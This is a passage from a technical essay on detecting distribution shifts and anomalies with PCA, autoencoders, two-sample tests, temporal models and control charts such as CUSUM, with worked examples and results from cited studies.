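The natural reply to the zero-error proof is to check the code as well as the error. An input far out in the learned subspace has an extreme code, even if the model reconstructs it perfectly. For PCA, the usual measure is Hotelling's T-squared. If h_k is an observation's position along the k-th kept component and λ_k is the variance of that component in the reference period, then

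T² = Σ h_k² / λ_k

with the sum running over the kept components. This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the mean while allowing for the data's variances and correlations.

In the two-district model, T² averages 1 in the reference period and 4 when the variance of the shared movement quadruples. The point (100, 100) has a T² of about 10,000 and no residual error, while (2, −2) has a T² of zero and a residual error of 8. Nomikos and MacGregor's charts for the polymer reactor covered both kinds of movement because either statistic alone can miss a shift. Together, T² and residual error detect any single point far enough from the centre of the data.

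A day halfway between working days and holidays falls in a gap near the centre of the training codes. A linear model reconstructs it well, and its T² is low because it is close to the overall mean, so both measures can miss it. To catch it, an analyst can fit a separate distribution to each group of codes or measure the distance to the nearest training codes, although searching the training data for every new input is slow.

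Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the combination on nonlinear autoencoders. They trained each autoencoder on a single MNIST digit and used the other nine digits as anomalies. They divided the code distance and the reconstruction error each by its standard deviation on held-out normal images, then added the results. With a code of eight numbers, this raised the AUC from 0.861 to 0.912 when the normal digit was 3, and from 0.778 to 0.836 when it was 8.

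The benefit of adding the distance depended on the size of the code. When the normal digit was 5, adding it lowered the AUC from 0.920 to 0.802 with a two-number code but raised the AUC from 0.807 to 0.944 with 32 numbers. With 512 numbers, adding the distance lowered the AUC for the digit 0 from 0.848 to 0.773. Large codes may have many directions in which normal images barely vary, and dividing by such small variances magnifies noise.

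Bouman and Heskes doubt that distance or density in the code is reliable, because an anomaly can have a code close to those of normal data. The combined check still catches an anomaly with exactly the same code as a normal image, because the decoder rebuilds it as that normal image and the error is large. The difficult cases arise where a small change in the code produces a very different image, as at the border between the 0s and 1s, where Bouman and Heskes found their blended digit.

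### Smaller codes

A smaller code can help. In tests by Denouden and colleagues, reconstruction error alone gave an AUC of 0.989 for the digit 0 with an eight-number code and 0.854 with a 128-number code. But shrinking the code can't remove the problem, since even a one-number linear code reconstructs every point on an infinitely long line.

The CMS Collaboration (2025) ran into this limit at CERN while developing a search for signs of dark matter. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, it trained an autoencoder on eight measurements of simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. The normal jets came from top quarks, and the anomalies were jets that would contain some dark matter. When the autoencoder compressed the eight measurements to six numbers, the AUC for telling the two kinds of jet apart by reconstruction error was close to 0.5, which is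 chance level. Compressing to five, four, three or two numbers made little difference.

The AUC rose early in training, then fell back to about 0.5 as the network got better at reconstructing normal jets. An analyst who stopped training at the lowest error on normal data would have chosen a version that couldn't recognise the anomalies.

### Normalised autoencoders

Yoon and colleagues' solution is to change the training so that low error in one place has a cost elsewhere. Their normalised autoencoder turns the reconstruction error e(x) into a probability density:

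p(x) = exp(−e(x) / T) / Ω

T is a setting called the temperature, and Ω is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The two-district PCA model can't satisfy this formula because its error is zero along an infinite line, so exp(−e(x) / T) equals 1 everywhere on it and the total is infinite. A valid model's error must grow with distance along the line.

Training maximises the probability of the training data, so each step lowers the error on real examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model's current distribution. If the network reconstructs an outlier well, the formula gives it a high density. The outlier should then turn up among the samples, and training raises its error. Yoon and colleagues show that in the linear case the density becomes a normal distribution, which under certain conditions has the same covariance as the data. The error then measures distance in every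 direction, inside the subspace and outside it.

The new training raised the AUC for the missing digit 1 from 0.131 to 0.919. Averaged over all ten missing digits, it rose from 0.677 to 0.955. For the network trained on photographs, it rose to 0.920 for house numbers and 0.963 for grey squares. These results depended on the sampling method, which started the search for well-reconstructed inputs from images produced by the decoder. With two standard sampling methods, the averages for the digits were only 0.679 and 0.682, hardly better than the plain autoencoder. The researchers also tuned their settings on a separate set of known outliers, which an operator preparing for an unknown shift may not have.

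The CMS Collaboration found the method difficult to train. At first both terms in the loss grew out of control. A modified loss prevented that, but after about 4,000 passes through the data the AUC began to fall, and the decline was not visible in the loss. The physicists then trained the network to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the model's samples and the real data, which is the average distance the samples would have to move to match the data. Training became stable, and anomaly detection was best when the distance was lowest. Training could take up to ten times as long, but scoring new data took no longer than with a plain autoencoder. The network also worked without a narrow code.

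This is good evidence that the training objective matters more than the size of the code. But both studies tested whether a model can recognise individual unfamiliar items, and an unfamiliar item is easier to define than a shift. A month can contain only familiar days in unfamiliar proportions, such as twice the usual number of holidays. An analyst has to compare whole batches to detect that.

### Tests on codes

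Papers use "autoencoder drift detection" for two methods. Heyden et al. and Kaminskyi et al. monitor the reconstruction error. Other researchers use the encoder to compute codes for a reference batch and a new batch, then apply a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of codes plausibly come from the same distribution. The decoder may help to train the encoder, but the test doesn't use the reconstruction.

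Monitoring the reconstruction error and monitoring the codes can give opposite answers, so good results for one method are not evidence for the other. If the shared movement of the two districts grows and their difference varies as before, the codes spread out and the reconstruction error stays the same. If the variance of the difference rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the shared movement doesn't change, the error rises tenfold and the codes keep the same distribution.

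In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They altered some or all of the images in a new batch by adding noise, rotating or shifting them, removing examples of one class, or making small changes designed to fool a classifier. They then compared the new batch with unaltered images in several ways, at a 5% significance level, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data.

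Each cell shows the share of simulated shifts detected. When a method produced several numbers per image, the researchers tested each one separately and corrected for the number of tests.

| What the test used | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities from an image classifier | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Codes from an untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
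| Codes from a trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% |
| Random projections | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| A classifier trained to separate old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| The image classifier's predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |

The class probabilities ranked first at all three batch sizes, and an operator who runs a classifier already has them. When the researchers instead tested all the numbers jointly, with 1,000 images, the untrained autoencoder detected the most shifts (61%), followed by the trained one (59%) and the class probabilities (50%). An untrained autoencoder has random weights and can't reconstruct its input, so its reconstruction error would be useless. Its success shows that these results depend little on what an autoencoder learns about normal data.

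### Later comparisons

Later work has weakened the case for relying on class probabilities alone. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, repeated the experiments with a more flexible test. They used automated machine learning to train a model on half of the images to score old images high and new ones low, then compared the average scores of old and new images in the other half. With 10,000 images, this test detected 87% of shifts from raw pixels, compared with 79% for the original test on class probabilities. The flexible test needs enough data to learn what has changed, and with 50 images it detected 37% of shifts, compared with 47% for the original test.

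Kübler and colleagues also ran their test on the class probabilities. With 10,000 images, it detected faint random noise in only 3% of trials, compared with 80% when run on the pixels. A good classifier's outputs barely change when faint noise is added, so they contain almost no information about the noise.

In medical imaging too, which test works better depends on the kind of shift. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared tests on mammograms. When the mix of scanners changed, a test on the classifier's outputs detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations, while tests on features from trained image encoders detected at least 80%. When the researchers changed how common each class was, the test on outputs did better than the tests on features.

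It therefore makes sense to monitor both the features and the classifier's outputs. Roschewitz and colleagues run the two kinds of test together and tighten the significance level to allow for the extra test. The adjustment is small. A classifier with four classes needs four tests on its outputs, each run at 1.25% to keep the overall false alarm rate at no more than 5%. Adding one test on the features lowers the level for each test to 1%. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a smaller benefit in work on chest X-rays, where autoencoder codes and classifier outputs together were more sensitive than codes alone, but outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the combination.

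Other representations may work as well as class probabilities. *Failing Conceptually* (2021) tested for changes in concepts that people can understand. Its detectors matched or beat class probabilities in every case, and also indicated which concepts had changed. The ranking of methods may also differ for the kind of tabular data a bank or utility has. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021), which compared methods on 21 tabular datasets, points out that earlier comparisons had mainly used images and that the same statistical test can behave differently across datasets.

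## Treating each period separately or modelling the order of events

An autoencoder that scores each day separately ignores the order of the days, so it can miss an important change. Suppose a city has as many cold days as usual, but they come in one long spell instead of a few at a time. Each day looks familiar, yet the power stations' fuel stocks fall much further than in an ordinary winter. A temporal autoencoder could detect this because it uses the order of the days. Its weakness is that after some lasting changes its error soon returns almost to normal.

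An autoencoder can capture order on one time scale and ignore it on another. The city's model, which compresses a day of hourly readings, captures the order of hours within a day but not the order of days. AECDD, the detector that Kaminskyi and colleagues tested on sine waves, captures the order of individual readings. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes it as an LSTM autoencoder, which reads a sequence step by step. That design suited the test, in which the waves changed period but not height.

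### A new model for each period

The simplest design applies one frozen static autoencoder to every period. Some analysts fit a new autoencoder to each month, but the errors are then not comparable, because each model has adapted to its own month. In the two-district example, suppose working habits change and the correlation between offices and homes goes from 0.95 to −0.95. The frozen model's error rises from 0.05 to 1.95. A model fitted to the new data keeps the difference between the districts instead of their average, and its error is 0.05 again. An analyst who compared only the errors of the two fitted models would miss the reversal.

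The error of a refitted model measures how well a few numbers can summarise that month, not whether the month differs from earlier ones. Comparing codes doesn't help either, since one month's model may give busy days positive codes and the next month's may give them negative ones. It is fairer to score each month with the models from other months as well as its own. Thomas and colleagues did this with language models when they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the same year's text.

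### Flights before and during the pandemic

In *A Simple and Powerful Framework for Stable Dynamic Network Embedding*, Davis, Gallagher and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using records of flights between 17,388 airports over the 36 months from 2019 to 2021. They gave each airport a code for each month, so that airports with similar connections had similar codes, and followed the codes over time.

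If an analyst fits each month separately, the codes for different months can't be compared. The existing method GloDyNE tries to avoid this by starting each month's training from the previous month's result. Davis and colleagues instead put the 36 monthly tables of connections side by side and fitted them all at once, a technique called unfolding. They first tested these approaches on a small artificial network in which one group of nodes changed its behaviour and another didn't. The unchanged group appeared to move a long way with separate fits and a little with GloDyNE, but stayed in place with unfolding.

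On the flight data, GloDyNE's codes drifted smoothly through all three years, with no seasonal pattern and no break for the pandemic. The codes from the unfolded version of a similar method followed a clear yearly cycle and changed abruptly in early 2020, slightly earlier for Italian airports than for British ones. That version took 55 minutes to compute, while GloDyNE took over six hours. Another unfolded version showed two waves of disruption in Europe, the first shorter and more severe than the second.

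If anything, this result counts against modelling the order of the months. Davis and colleagues require that shuffling the months make no difference to the codes, so unfolding ignores their order. Unfolding works because all the months share one set of coordinates. A model that assumes gradual change is a poor choice for detecting an abrupt one. GloDyNE uses the order of the months, and it smoothed the pandemic away because its training keeps each month close to the one before.

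Davis and colleagues fitted all 36 months together after the events, so unfolding isn't a monitoring method. It also didn't settle whether the old regime had returned. When they sorted the months into five groups, one unfolded method grouped the months after the pandemic with those before it, as a return to normal, while another put them in separate groups.

Different methods can also give different dates for a change. *Fast and Attributed Change Detection on Dynamic Graphs with Density of States* (2023) examined weekly flight networks from January to July 2020. Its method gave the highest scores to the weeks of 17 and 24 March, when the European Union was closing its borders to most non-essential travel. A rival method picked out the week of 11 February, when there were restrictions on flights to China. Both changes were real, so we can't tell from the dates alone which method is better.

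### What a temporal autoencoder takes in and rebuilds

The most direct way to include order is to stack several periods into one long input. For the city, a week of daily demand and temperature makes 14 numbers, and the autoencoder compresses and rebuilds all 14. According to *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), the usual score is the squared reconstruction error averaged over the steps in the window. PCA can use stacked periods too. A fully connected network learns separate weights for each position in the window, so learning a pattern from Tuesdays doesn't help it with the same pattern on a Thursday.

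A convolutional autoencoder avoids this by applying the same small filter at every position. In *TRACE*, Gadirov, Westra and Frey (2026) used one on simulations of fluid flowing past an obstacle. They stacked three consecutive frames into a block and ran the filters across its height, width and time.

A recurrent autoencoder processes the periods one at a time and updates a running summary after each. In *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) built one for 51 sensors on an industrial pump. The encoder processed five successive minutes of data, 255 numbers in all, and its final summary was eight numbers. The decoder received five copies of that summary and rebuilt the five minutes from them.

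A model can also encode each period separately and use a rule to predict the next code from the current one. A Koopman autoencoder uses a linear rule, zₖ₊₁ ≈ Azₖ, where zₖ is the code for period k and A is a matrix learned in training. Such a model has two kinds of error: the usual gap between the input and its reconstruction, and the gap between the new code and the one the rule predicted.

All of these models resemble next-step forecasters, and *Deep Learning for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zamanzadeh Darban, Webb and colleagues, 2022) treats forecasting and reconstruction as the two main approaches. An autoencoder receives today's demand as part of its input, whereas a forecaster predicts it from earlier days alone. The forecaster's error is available as soon as today's reading arrives, without waiting for labels, because the outcome it predicts is just the next input. A low next-step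 error doesn't mean that other predictions, such as the bank's repayment forecasts, are still accurate.

### Two changes in a series with memory

Let xₜ be the city's demand on day t, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that

xₜ = 0.9xₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is new noise each day. For the variance of demand to stay at 1, the variance of the noise must be 1 − 0.81 = 0.19.

Three frozen models illustrate the difference. A static model that treats each day separately and has no latent code predicts the old mean, 0. A next-step model predicts 0.9xₜ₋₁. A one-component PCA model of pairs of successive days reconstructs each day as the average of the two. It is about the simplest temporal autoencoder. The table gives each model's expected squared error, summed over both days for the PCA model.

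| Model | Normal | Dependence vanishes | Demand rises by 5: first day | Demand rises by 5: later days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, predicts the old mean | 1 | 1 | 26 | 26 |
| Next-step | 0.19 | 1.81 | 25.19 | 0.44 |
| One component on pairs | 0.10 | 1.00 | 12.60 | 0.10 |

In the column where dependence vanishes, each day's demand has the same distribution as before but is now independent of the previous day's, so the static model's error can't change. The next-step model still forecasts 0.9xₜ₋₁, which is now unrelated to xₜ, so its error is the variance of demand plus the variance of the forecast, 1 + 0.81. For the pairs, the error is 1 minus the correlation between the two days, the same formula as for the two districts, and it rises tenfold.

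If the correlation between successive days changes to r and the variance stays at 1, the next-step error becomes 1.81 − 1.8r. It falls to about 0.03 if r rises to 0.99. So when cold days start to come in long spells, a temporal model's error may fall.

In the last two columns, the average level of demand rises by 5 and stays there, but the daily pattern around it doesn't change. The static model is too low by 5 every day, which adds 25 to its squared error until someone updates it. The next-step model is too low by 5 only on the first day. After that, it forecasts from a day at the new level, so it is too low by 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5, and its squared error settles at 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. The jump stops affecting the model of pairs as soon as both days are at the new level.

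If a forecast gives yesterday's value a weight of w, a lasting jump of size d still adds (1 − w)²d² to its squared error after the first day. With w = 1, the forecast repeats yesterday's value and the jump adds nothing. The French electricity forecaster used the previous day's demand as an input, so it may have absorbed part of the lockdown's effect in this way.

The jump is still partly visible in the next-step model's residuals. Their mean is now 0.5, and since the noise has a standard deviation of 0.44, a 12-day average would be about four standard errors from zero. A jump of 1 would be much harder to detect with this model, because it would raise the next-step error only from 0.19 to 0.20, while the static error would double.

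On the first day, the temporal model gives the stronger signal. A jump of 5 raises its next-step error to about 130 times the usual size, compared with 26 times for the static model, because the temporal model has less ordinary variation to obscure the jump. But a single spike is easy to dismiss as an outlier. A one-day drop of 5, like other temporary shocks, causes two bursts of error, 25.19 on the day itself and 20.44 on the next, whereas a lasting drop causes only one.

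The two kinds of error complement each other. If demand is normally distributed, then apart from a constant, minus twice the log density of a pair of days is

xₜ₋₁² + (xₜ − 0.9xₜ₋₁)² / 0.19

The part before the plus sign is the static error, and the part after it is the next-step error divided by its normal size. After a lasting jump, the static part is 26 times as high as usual. When the dependence vanishes, the next-step part is 9.5 times as high as usual. Someone who can run both models therefore has little reason to use only one.

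### Dynamic factor models

Economists have long combined a code with dynamics. In a dynamic factor model, a few unobserved factors drive many indicators, such as employment, production and sales. In its simplest form,

yₜ = Λfₜ + εₜ

fₜ = Afₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here yₜ contains the indicators for month t, fₜ contains the factors, and Λ is a matrix that maps factors to indicators. The term εₜ is the part of each indicator that the factors don't explain, and uₜ is the month's shock to the factors. Without the equation for fₜ, the model is much the same as PCA.

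Andreini, Izzo and Ricco (2020), in *Deep Dynamic Factor Models*, replaced the linear link between indicators and factors with an autoencoder. Several layers encode hundreds of indicators into a few factors, a single layer reconstructs the indicators from those factors, and the factors follow a dynamic equation. They also adapted the training to data that arrive at different frequencies and on different dates. In tests on US data as it stood at each date, the model's root mean squared forecast errors were up to about 15% lower than those of a standard dynamic factor model and a simple autoregression.

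The separate terms can help describe a shock. If every indicator falls in the proportions of an ordinary recession, the factors can account for the fall and most of the surprise is in uₜ. If restaurants and airlines fall much further relative to factories than in past recessions, εₜ also becomes large. A static autoencoder has only an error like εₜ, so it could reconstruct a very deep recession well as long as the proportions were familiar.

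Andreini and colleagues finished this version in July 2020, too early to test the model on the whole pandemic. *Bridging Dynamic Factor Models and Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Nowcasting GDP* (2024) covered the first three quarters of 2020 for South Korea. It found that adding a continuous-time neural network to a standard dynamic factor model lowered the errors, but three quarters are too few to tell skill from luck. The New York Fed's relaunched nowcast also comes from a dynamic factor model, yet its errors were much larger after 2020 than before. Forecasts from a model of how the economy normally moves from one month to the next can still become less accurate when that movement changes.

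### Comparisons on machines and simulations

Sánchez and colleagues' pump study is the cleanest comparison of static and temporal autoencoders. The static autoencoder compressed 51 readings from a single minute into eight numbers, and the temporal one, an LSTM, used a code of the same size. The researchers trained both only on healthy data and used the training errors to set an alarm threshold. They then tested the models on seven faults that maintenance staff had recorded.

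| Autoencoder | Precision | Recall | Healthy data correctly passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.933 | 0.997 | 0.949 | 0.964 |
| Static, adjusted for correlated errors | 0.934 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.966 |
| LSTM, five-minute windows | 0.935 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.965 |

The LSTM's F1 score was 0.001 higher than the plain static model's. A static model that allowed for correlations between the sensors' errors did slightly better than both. The faults mostly lasted for hours or days, so the order of the readings within a five-minute window may have added little.

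These scores barely reflect how well a model detects brief faults, because they count minutes rather than events. The seven faults lasted about 241 hours in total. The longest lasted 140 hours and the shortest 42 minutes. A detector that missed the shortest fault but caught every minute of the other six would still have a recall of 0.997, the same as two of the three models.

In the fluid simulations, Gadirov and colleagues tested a single-frame autoencoder and their three-frame version on the same data with the same error threshold. The single-frame model flagged images with unusual local turbulence. The three-frame model mostly flagged irregular motion, and it merged what would have been several nearly identical detections into one. They conclude that the three-frame model can identify abnormal changes that aren't visible in separate frames. But they judged this by inspecting examples,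 without labelled anomalies or accuracy figures. Some merging would also happen in any method that scores three frames together.

Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, used 63 days of minute-by-minute data from a chemical plant that makes ethylene and propylene. They scored overlapping one-day windows with PCA and an autoencoder, neither of which took earlier windows into account. Both models' errors rose clearly during a two-week shutdown and the start-up that followed. Neither model's error rose clearly during four kinds of minor event: high temperatures in the plant's cold section, low temperatures there, a cut in production and a rapid increase in production.

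Averaging over a day may explain some of these misses, since the low-temperature event lasted only 40 minutes, but not all of them, because one spell of high temperature lasted 34 hours. Adding dynamics didn't solve the problem either. Mukherjee and colleagues used a Koopman autoencoder to measure how fast the code was changing, but it too responded mainly to the shutdown and start-up.

Only Mukherjee and colleagues' own method had peaks around the minor events. It treats each window as a greyscale picture, with a row for each sensor and a column for each minute. At each level of brightness, it counts the connected dark regions and subtracts the number of holes in them. A small neural network then learns how quickly these numbers change from window to window. So modelling the order of events seemed to help, but only with a different description of the data.

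One reason to be cautious about that success is that the network learned from the same 63 days on which its peaks appeared. Mukherjee and colleagues also report peaks at events in a separate 62-day record, but by their account they gave the network only that record's first window and then let it run forward by itself. If so, later events couldn't have influenced its output, and peaks that match them aren't evidence that it detected them.

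### When a longer memory helps

*dyngraph2vec* (Goyal, Chhetri and Canedo, 2018) compared stacked and recurrent encoders on networks that change over time. The models predicted the next snapshot of a network from several past ones, so the paper measured prediction error rather than reconstruction error. The score, mean average precision, is higher when a model ranks the links that appear in the next snapshot above those that don't.

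On monthly records of which physicists had written papers together, a model that stacked three snapshots scored 0.395. A recurrent model given the same three snapshots scored 0.545, and one that compressed each snapshot before passing it to the recurrent layers scored 0.595. With eight snapshots, these two recurrent models reached 0.729 and 0.739. The stacked model also improved with more history at first, but did worse with ten snapshots than with eight.

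The longer memory did not help on an artificial network in which a single earlier snapshot contained all the useful information. An older method that used only the previous snapshot scored 0.965, while the three new models scored between 0.950 and 0.958. The series with memory is similar in that earlier days add no information once a model has yesterday's demand, so including them only means more weights to estimate.

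Stacking also takes more memory as snapshots are added. With 2,000 nodes and a first layer of 500 units, one snapshot needs a million weights in that layer and ten snapshots need ten million. Goyal and colleagues had to use samples of 2,000 nodes, and they kept running out of memory with more than ten snapshots.

### Simple models on anomaly benchmarks

Complicated temporal networks often do no better than very simple models. In *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026) predicted each value of a series as a weighted sum of recent values and used the squared error as the anomaly score. Ordinary least squares gives the best weights directly, without the repeated adjustments needed to train a neural network. They tested the method on five collections of single series, including cloud-computing measurements and power-grid data, and five collections of multivariate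 series. The method consistently matched or beat recent deep detectors while using a small fraction of the computation.

*Fault Detection in Solar Thermal Systems using Probabilistic Reconstructions* (2025) reviews similar findings. When researchers kept only the least problematic benchmarks and corrected flaws in how earlier work had measured success, simple methods consistently did better than elaborate ones. PCA reconstruction with a simple rescaling of the errors did best in one comparison.

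Yugay and colleagues have a theoretical explanation. If a series is a stationary Gaussian process, the best prediction from a fixed number of past values is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights and error variance at every step. A larger squared error then means a less probable new value, and a neural network can't improve on that ranking. Their practical explanation is that least squares always finds the best weights for its training data, while training a deep network may not.

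Neither argument covers every series. Suppose xₜ = 2xₜ₋₁² − 1, starting from a typical value between −1 and 1. This is another U-shaped relation with zero correlation, so the best linear forecast is always the mean, 0. If the dependence disappeared but the distribution of values stayed the same, the linear model's mean squared error would stay at 0.5, while that of a nonlinear model that had learned the rule would rise from 0 to 1. Yugay and colleagues accept that deep models may be worthwhile for data with more complex patterns, and call for benchmarks that contain them.

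Also, most of the benchmarks test whether a detector can find a faulty stretch in an otherwise normal series, which is different from detecting a regime change. A method that reacts sharply and then recovers may do well on them. The next-step model's single spike would count as a success if the label marked only the moment of the jump, but it would be much less useful to someone who needs to know whether the old regime is still in force a month later. A linear model on recent values is still a sensible baseline, because it takes little compute and any more elaborate method should have to outperform it.

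### Blurred dates and correlated errors

Measuring error over windows of readings makes it harder to date a change. One strange reading affects every window that contains it, so if each window holds 24 hourly readings, it raises the error in 24 windows. Methods that compare the readings just before each moment with those just after it make the date even less precise. De Ryck, De Vos and Bertrand (2020), in *Change Point Detection in Time Series Data using Autoencoders*, note that with windows of N readings, a single change produces a peak 2N − 1 steps wide, which is 47 hours for 24 hourly readings. Noise then breaks the peak into several smaller ones, so counting every peak as a change gives too many changes.

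De Ryck and colleagues also found ordinary autoencoders poorly suited to the task because their codes move even when nothing important has changed. If a machine vibrates steadily, each window starts at a different point in the vibration, and the code has to record where. They therefore divided the code into two parts and added a penalty for changes in one of them from window to window:

loss = ‖yₜ − ỹₜ‖ + λ‖sₜ − sₜ₋₁‖

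Here yₜ is the window, ỹₜ its reconstruction, and sₜ the part of the code that should stay constant between changes. The rest of the code can record the starting point. A second autoencoder does the same for the frequencies in each window, since ordinary autoencoders make poor use of correlation over time. The detector compares values of s and treats a large difference as a change. To merge the broken peaks, it smooths the scores and keeps only peaks that stand well above the dips around them. The method needs readings from after the change, so De Ryck and colleagues intend it for stored data rather than live alarms.

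Overlapping windows also produce correlated errors. Two successive 24-hour windows share 23 readings, so if one has a high error, the other probably will too. A hundred such errors provide far less evidence than a hundred independent ones, and an alarm threshold has to allow for this.

Static errors can also be correlated, for a different reason. In the series with memory, a day of unusually high demand is usually followed by another. If demand is normally distributed, the average of 30 static squared errors is only about as reliable as the average of four independent ones. The next-step model's errors are independent in normal times because each depends only on that day's new noise. A good temporal forecaster can therefore simplify the monitor's statistics, while a windowed autoencoder may complicate them.

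### Seasons and changes in workload

Temporal models need more data than static ones. Seven years of records contain about 2,550 days but only 365 separate weeks and seven winters. A static model can use each day as an example, whereas a model of whole weeks has seven times as many inputs and one-seventh as many non-overlapping examples. Using overlapping weeks only partly makes up for this.

If the training data don't cover a full cycle, a temporal model can flag an ordinary transition as a shift. For example, data from January to May don't include the change from spring to summer, so a model trained on them may flag that change even if a particular June day closely resembles a warm day in May.

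Machines have similar cycles in their workload. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) applied an LSTM autoencoder to engine records. In the two datasets with several operating conditions, those conditions remained the main source of error even after a correction for them. Sudden changes in load also caused brief false alarms. The proposed solution is to raise an alarm only when the error stays above the threshold for five windows in a row.

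That rule suits changes that keep the error high, but it could discard the most important signal from a next-step model. After the city's demand jumped by 5, the error was very high for one day and then dropped to 0.44. A rule that required five high days would miss the jump unless its threshold was below 0.44, and a threshold that low would count many ordinary days as high.

Errors can also vary over the normal course of a process. Gadirov and colleagues trained another autoencoder on a simulation of liquid droplets and scored each moment separately. The four moments with the highest errors were all among the first 18 of 600 steps, when the liquid was still in two compact drops. Misplacing a dense drop by even one grid cell produces a large error, while thinly spread liquid is easier to reconstruct. To avoid mistaking this normal variation for a change, an analyst can compare each moment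 with the same stage of earlier runs, or each month with the same month of earlier years. This requires a long reference period. The flight records that Davis and colleagues used begin in 2019, so anyone monitoring them in March 2020 would have had only one earlier March for comparison.

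## Turning an error series into an alarm

A model's error varies from day to day even when nothing has changed, so an operator needs a rule for deciding when a rise is worth acting on. A stricter rule raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. Engineers measure both effects with the average run length, the average number of readings until an alarm. It should be long while the process is unchanged, because every alarm is then false, and short after a change, when it is the average detection delay.

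Suppose the city utility records its forecaster's error each day, subtracts the average error in the reference period, and divides by that period's standard deviation. The result, z_t, averages 0 on ordinary days and has a standard deviation of 1.

### Percentile limits

An obvious rule is to raise an alarm when the error passes the 99th percentile of the reference errors. Errors pass that limit on 1% of ordinary days, causing about 3.65 false alarms a year. A utility that monitored ten models this way would get a false alarm about every ten days.

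A 99.9th-percentile limit would give one false alarm in 1,000 days instead of one in 100, but it would be much slower to detect a real rise in error. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and their average rises by one standard deviation. The 99th-percentile limit is 2.33 standard deviations above the old average, so errors exceed it on about 9% of days after the rise, and the average delay is 11 days. With the 99.9th percentile, the average delay is 55 days. A year of reference data is also too short to estimate the 99.9th percentile, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the single worst day.

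Both limits treat each day separately. Ten consecutive days at the 95th percentile are much stronger evidence of a change than one day at the 99.5th, but a 99th-percentile limit would raise an alarm only for the single day.

### Running averages and cumulative sums

Control charts, which factories have used for decades, can combine evidence from several days. An exponentially weighted average starts at w₀ = 0 and updates with each reading:

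w_t = λz_t + (1 − λ)w_{t−1}

With λ = 0.2, today's error has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the day before's 12.8%. The utility raises an alarm when w_t is more than L of its own standard deviations from zero. That standard deviation grows over the first few days and settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)), which is 1/3 when λ is 0.2.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the errors after subtracting an allowance k from each:

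S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds h. On ordinary days z_t averages zero, so the allowance k pulls the sum back toward its floor of zero. With k = 0.5, a rise of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day on average, so the sum takes about 10 days to pass h = 5. A rise of four standard deviations adds 3.5 a day, so the sum takes about two days. A second sum, with −z_t in place of z_t, detects falls. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that setting k to half the size of the shift gives the shortest average delay for a given run length between false alarms.

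The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for these rules and for a chart that checks each reading against limits of three standard deviations. All the figures allow for alarms in either direction.

| Shift in the average (standard deviations) | Single readings, ±3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | Weighted average, λ = 0.2, L = 2.938 | Weighted average, λ = 0.4, L = 2.959 |
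|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 | 58.5 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

With daily data, 465 readings is about 15 months. Each of the two sums produces half of those false alarms, so a utility that watched only for rises would get one about every 930 days. The 99th-percentile rule detects a rise of one standard deviation about as fast, but with nine times as many false alarms. These figures are averages, and false alarms come at irregular intervals, so a chart with an average run length of 465 still has roughly a 20% chance of a false alarm in its first 100 readings.

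In the chapter's example of 15 simulated readings, the average rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading onwards. No single reading passes the three-standard-deviation limits, but the CUSUM signals at the twelfth. The size of the sum also gives an estimate of the new average. Here the estimate is too low because the sum had been above zero since the second reading, so it mixes six readings from before the change with five from after it.

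An operator who has just corrected a model may want a more sensitive chart for a while, in case the correction didn't work. Starting the sums at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

One very bad day can still set off a CUSUM. If a storm produces an error 20 standard deviations above average, the sum passes 5 at once and takes about a month to fall back to 5. Capping z_t at 4 limits any one day's contribution to 3.5, but a forecaster that uses yesterday's demand will usually have a second bad day after the storm, and two such days can still push the sum past 5. The capped sum can also detect the lasting jump that a rule requiring five high days would miss. The next-step model's error stays slightly raised after the first day, and this small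 daily excess usually takes the sum past 5 within about a week.

### Skewed errors and estimated baselines

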